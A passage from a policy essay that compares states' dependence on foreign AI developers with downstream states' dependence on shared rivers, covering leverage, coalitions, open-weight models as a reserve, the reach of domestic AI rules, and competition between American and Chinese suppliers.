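Weaker states on rivers have also looked for leverage outside the river. Syria, downstream of Turkey on the Euphrates, sheltered Kurdish militants who were fighting the Turkish state. In 1987 Turkey promised to let an average of at least 500 cubic metres of water a second cross the border, and Syria promised to cooperate on security. But Syria kept sheltering the militants' leader until 1998, when Turkey threatened to invade and Syria expelled him. Such leverage can win a concession and later provoke the stronger side.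 The Netherlands would have a similar problem if it withheld ASML's machines, which contain American parts, from the United States, on which it relies for its defence.

Another option is to form a coalition. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve real choice. Six upstream states on the Nile made a comparable agreement on sharing the river, which opened for signature in 2010 and took effect in October 2024, although Egypt and Sudan refused to join. It gave Ethiopia diplomatic support, but the dam did more to change the balance of power on the river. A coalition over AI would be weak because the United States can offer its closest allies access one at a time and each has reason to accept, as Britain's request for its own exemption shows.

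Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, suggests a bargain that a larger coalition could demand, in which states accept binding rules on a few extreme risks, such as loss of control over the most advanced systems, in return for access to AI. Stauffacher expects most states to refuse the rules without that access. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is both a model for this bargain and a warning, since many developing countries think the nuclear powers never fully delivered the peaceful technology they promised. The June cut-off raises the same concern about AI, because states that are promised access depend on a government that can revoke it.

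States can also reduce their need for access. Stauffacher advises most of them to adapt open models instead of training frontier models, and to pool computing power by region. Stauffacher cites Switzerland's Apertus, whose weights, data and training methods are public, as a model that any country can build on. The closest equivalent on a river is a reservoir below the border. Egypt's Aswan High Dam stores more than a year of the Nile's flow, so Egypt can get through a dry year without Ethiopia's help. Likewise, nobody abroad can switch off a model that a ministry has downloaded, though that copy won't improve as frontier models do.

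In a letter to Virkkunen, Austria suggested that the EU consider hosting Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. Downstream states have no comparable option, because they cannot move a river's source. Moving servers alone would achieve little, because the US order applied to foreign users wherever they were and Anthropic would still have to obey American law. The whole company, or at least control of its models, would have to move, and the US government would be unlikely to allow that.

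Some governments expect the greatest return from adopting AI quickly. River states have also hurried to use water, partly to strengthen their claims to it. When Egypt began a huge irrigation scheme in its southern desert in the 1990s, Ethiopia objected that it would create new needs for Egypt to defend. A state's existing use of a river counts in deciding its fair share, but a hospital gains no legal right to Fable 5 by relying on it. Adopting AI quickly makes more sense if the hospital can switch models without rebuilding its systems.

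### Do rules at home reach developers abroad?

Most exposed states already have rules or guidance on AI, but these may not affect the companies that build the models, and the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks they mostly don't. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered through repeated delays, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that international agreements can't bind a US government that sees control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Leicht warns that the push for sovereignty leaves these states on a "permanent periphery" and advises them to govern how people use AI at home.

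Schwab and colleagues' survey of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, partly supports Leicht. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous conduct and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Nearly all the bodies that test AI lack the power to act on what they find.

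Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding that states can close many of these gaps at home before they agree on international limits. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the survey. But even a demanding law can fail to reach an American developer, so these drafts are better evidence that the two states are willing to regulate AI providers than that they are able to.

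There is sharper disagreement over whether a strict AI rule in one market will spread to others, as the EU's privacy rules did. Christoph argues that it mostly won't. Once companies had rebuilt their systems to meet the privacy rules, they had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere, but an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra paperwork only for Europe. In 2025 Iradukunda had argued the opposite about the EU's code of practice. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes a worldwide minimum for companies that signed it.

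Both can be right about different rules. A duty to publish a risk assessment is easier to confine to one market than a duty to make a model refuse certain requests. The June episode offers some evidence for Iradukunda's view, since Anthropic built the new filter to satisfy the US government and Fable 5 then went back on sale worldwide. But Washington could stop the company's sales everywhere, and Brussels can threaten only those in Europe.

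Leicht's advice to concentrate on use also leaves some risks unaddressed. Rules for hospitals and banks in Nairobi can prevent careless use of AI there, but they can't stop a thief in another country or an order from Washington that removes the model. Pakistan's experience shows that winning a legal argument doesn't secure the water. The EU has an advantage over Pakistan because it can fine a company or exclude it from a large market. A small exposed state would probably do better to copy the EU's duties on developers than to invent stricter ones, since companies that already comply in Europe could cheaply do the same there.

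### Two rival suppliers

A customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to a Chinese model the same evening, whereas a Pakistani farmer can't get the Chenab's water from any country but India. Anthropic's own test suggests that the Chinese model could do the task that had alarmed the US government. DW reported that more than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that the order put American leadership in AI at risk while China advanced quickly. Competition therefore gives the United States a reason not to cut off customers for long, which India lacks because no rival could take over its supply of water to Pakistan.

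The benefit depends on how much better American models are than the alternatives. If Chinese models stay a few months behind, losing access to an American model is an inconvenience. If the gap grows to several years, a ministry that relied on an American model to find flaws in its software may have no good substitute. An exposed state that switches to a Chinese model may only exchange dependence on the United States for dependence on China, although it could keep using an open-weight model after a quarrel with Beijing.

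Rivalry can also make a developer state more restrictive, because it worries that its rival will copy or steal a model it shares abroad. The G7's plan for trusted partners similarly aimed to help allies defend their networks against rivals such as China. A country that buys heavily from both sides might find that neither trusts it with the best models.

Rivalry between powerful states affects river politics mostly through money. When international lenders wouldn't pay for Ethiopia's dam, Chinese credit for the power lines helped the project go ahead, and Egypt lost some of its influence. Countries on the lower Mekong similarly accept projects from China, Japan and the United States. These rivals can't provide more water, but they can make it easier for a weaker state to refuse the strongest one.

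A second supplier helps exposed states much less with safety than with access. If Kenya refuses to buy a model without a certain safeguard, an American company may fear losing the sale to a Chinese company that agrees to add it, or may expect the Chinese company to refuse too. Each company also has reason to offer a cheaper model with fewer restrictions to win the contract. Kenya could counter this by setting the same conditions for both suppliers, which would be more likely to work if its neighbours adopted them too. But the conditions would bind only companies that want to sell there, and a model being tested in California or Hangzhou could break into a Kenyan hospital's computers without being on sale in Kenya.
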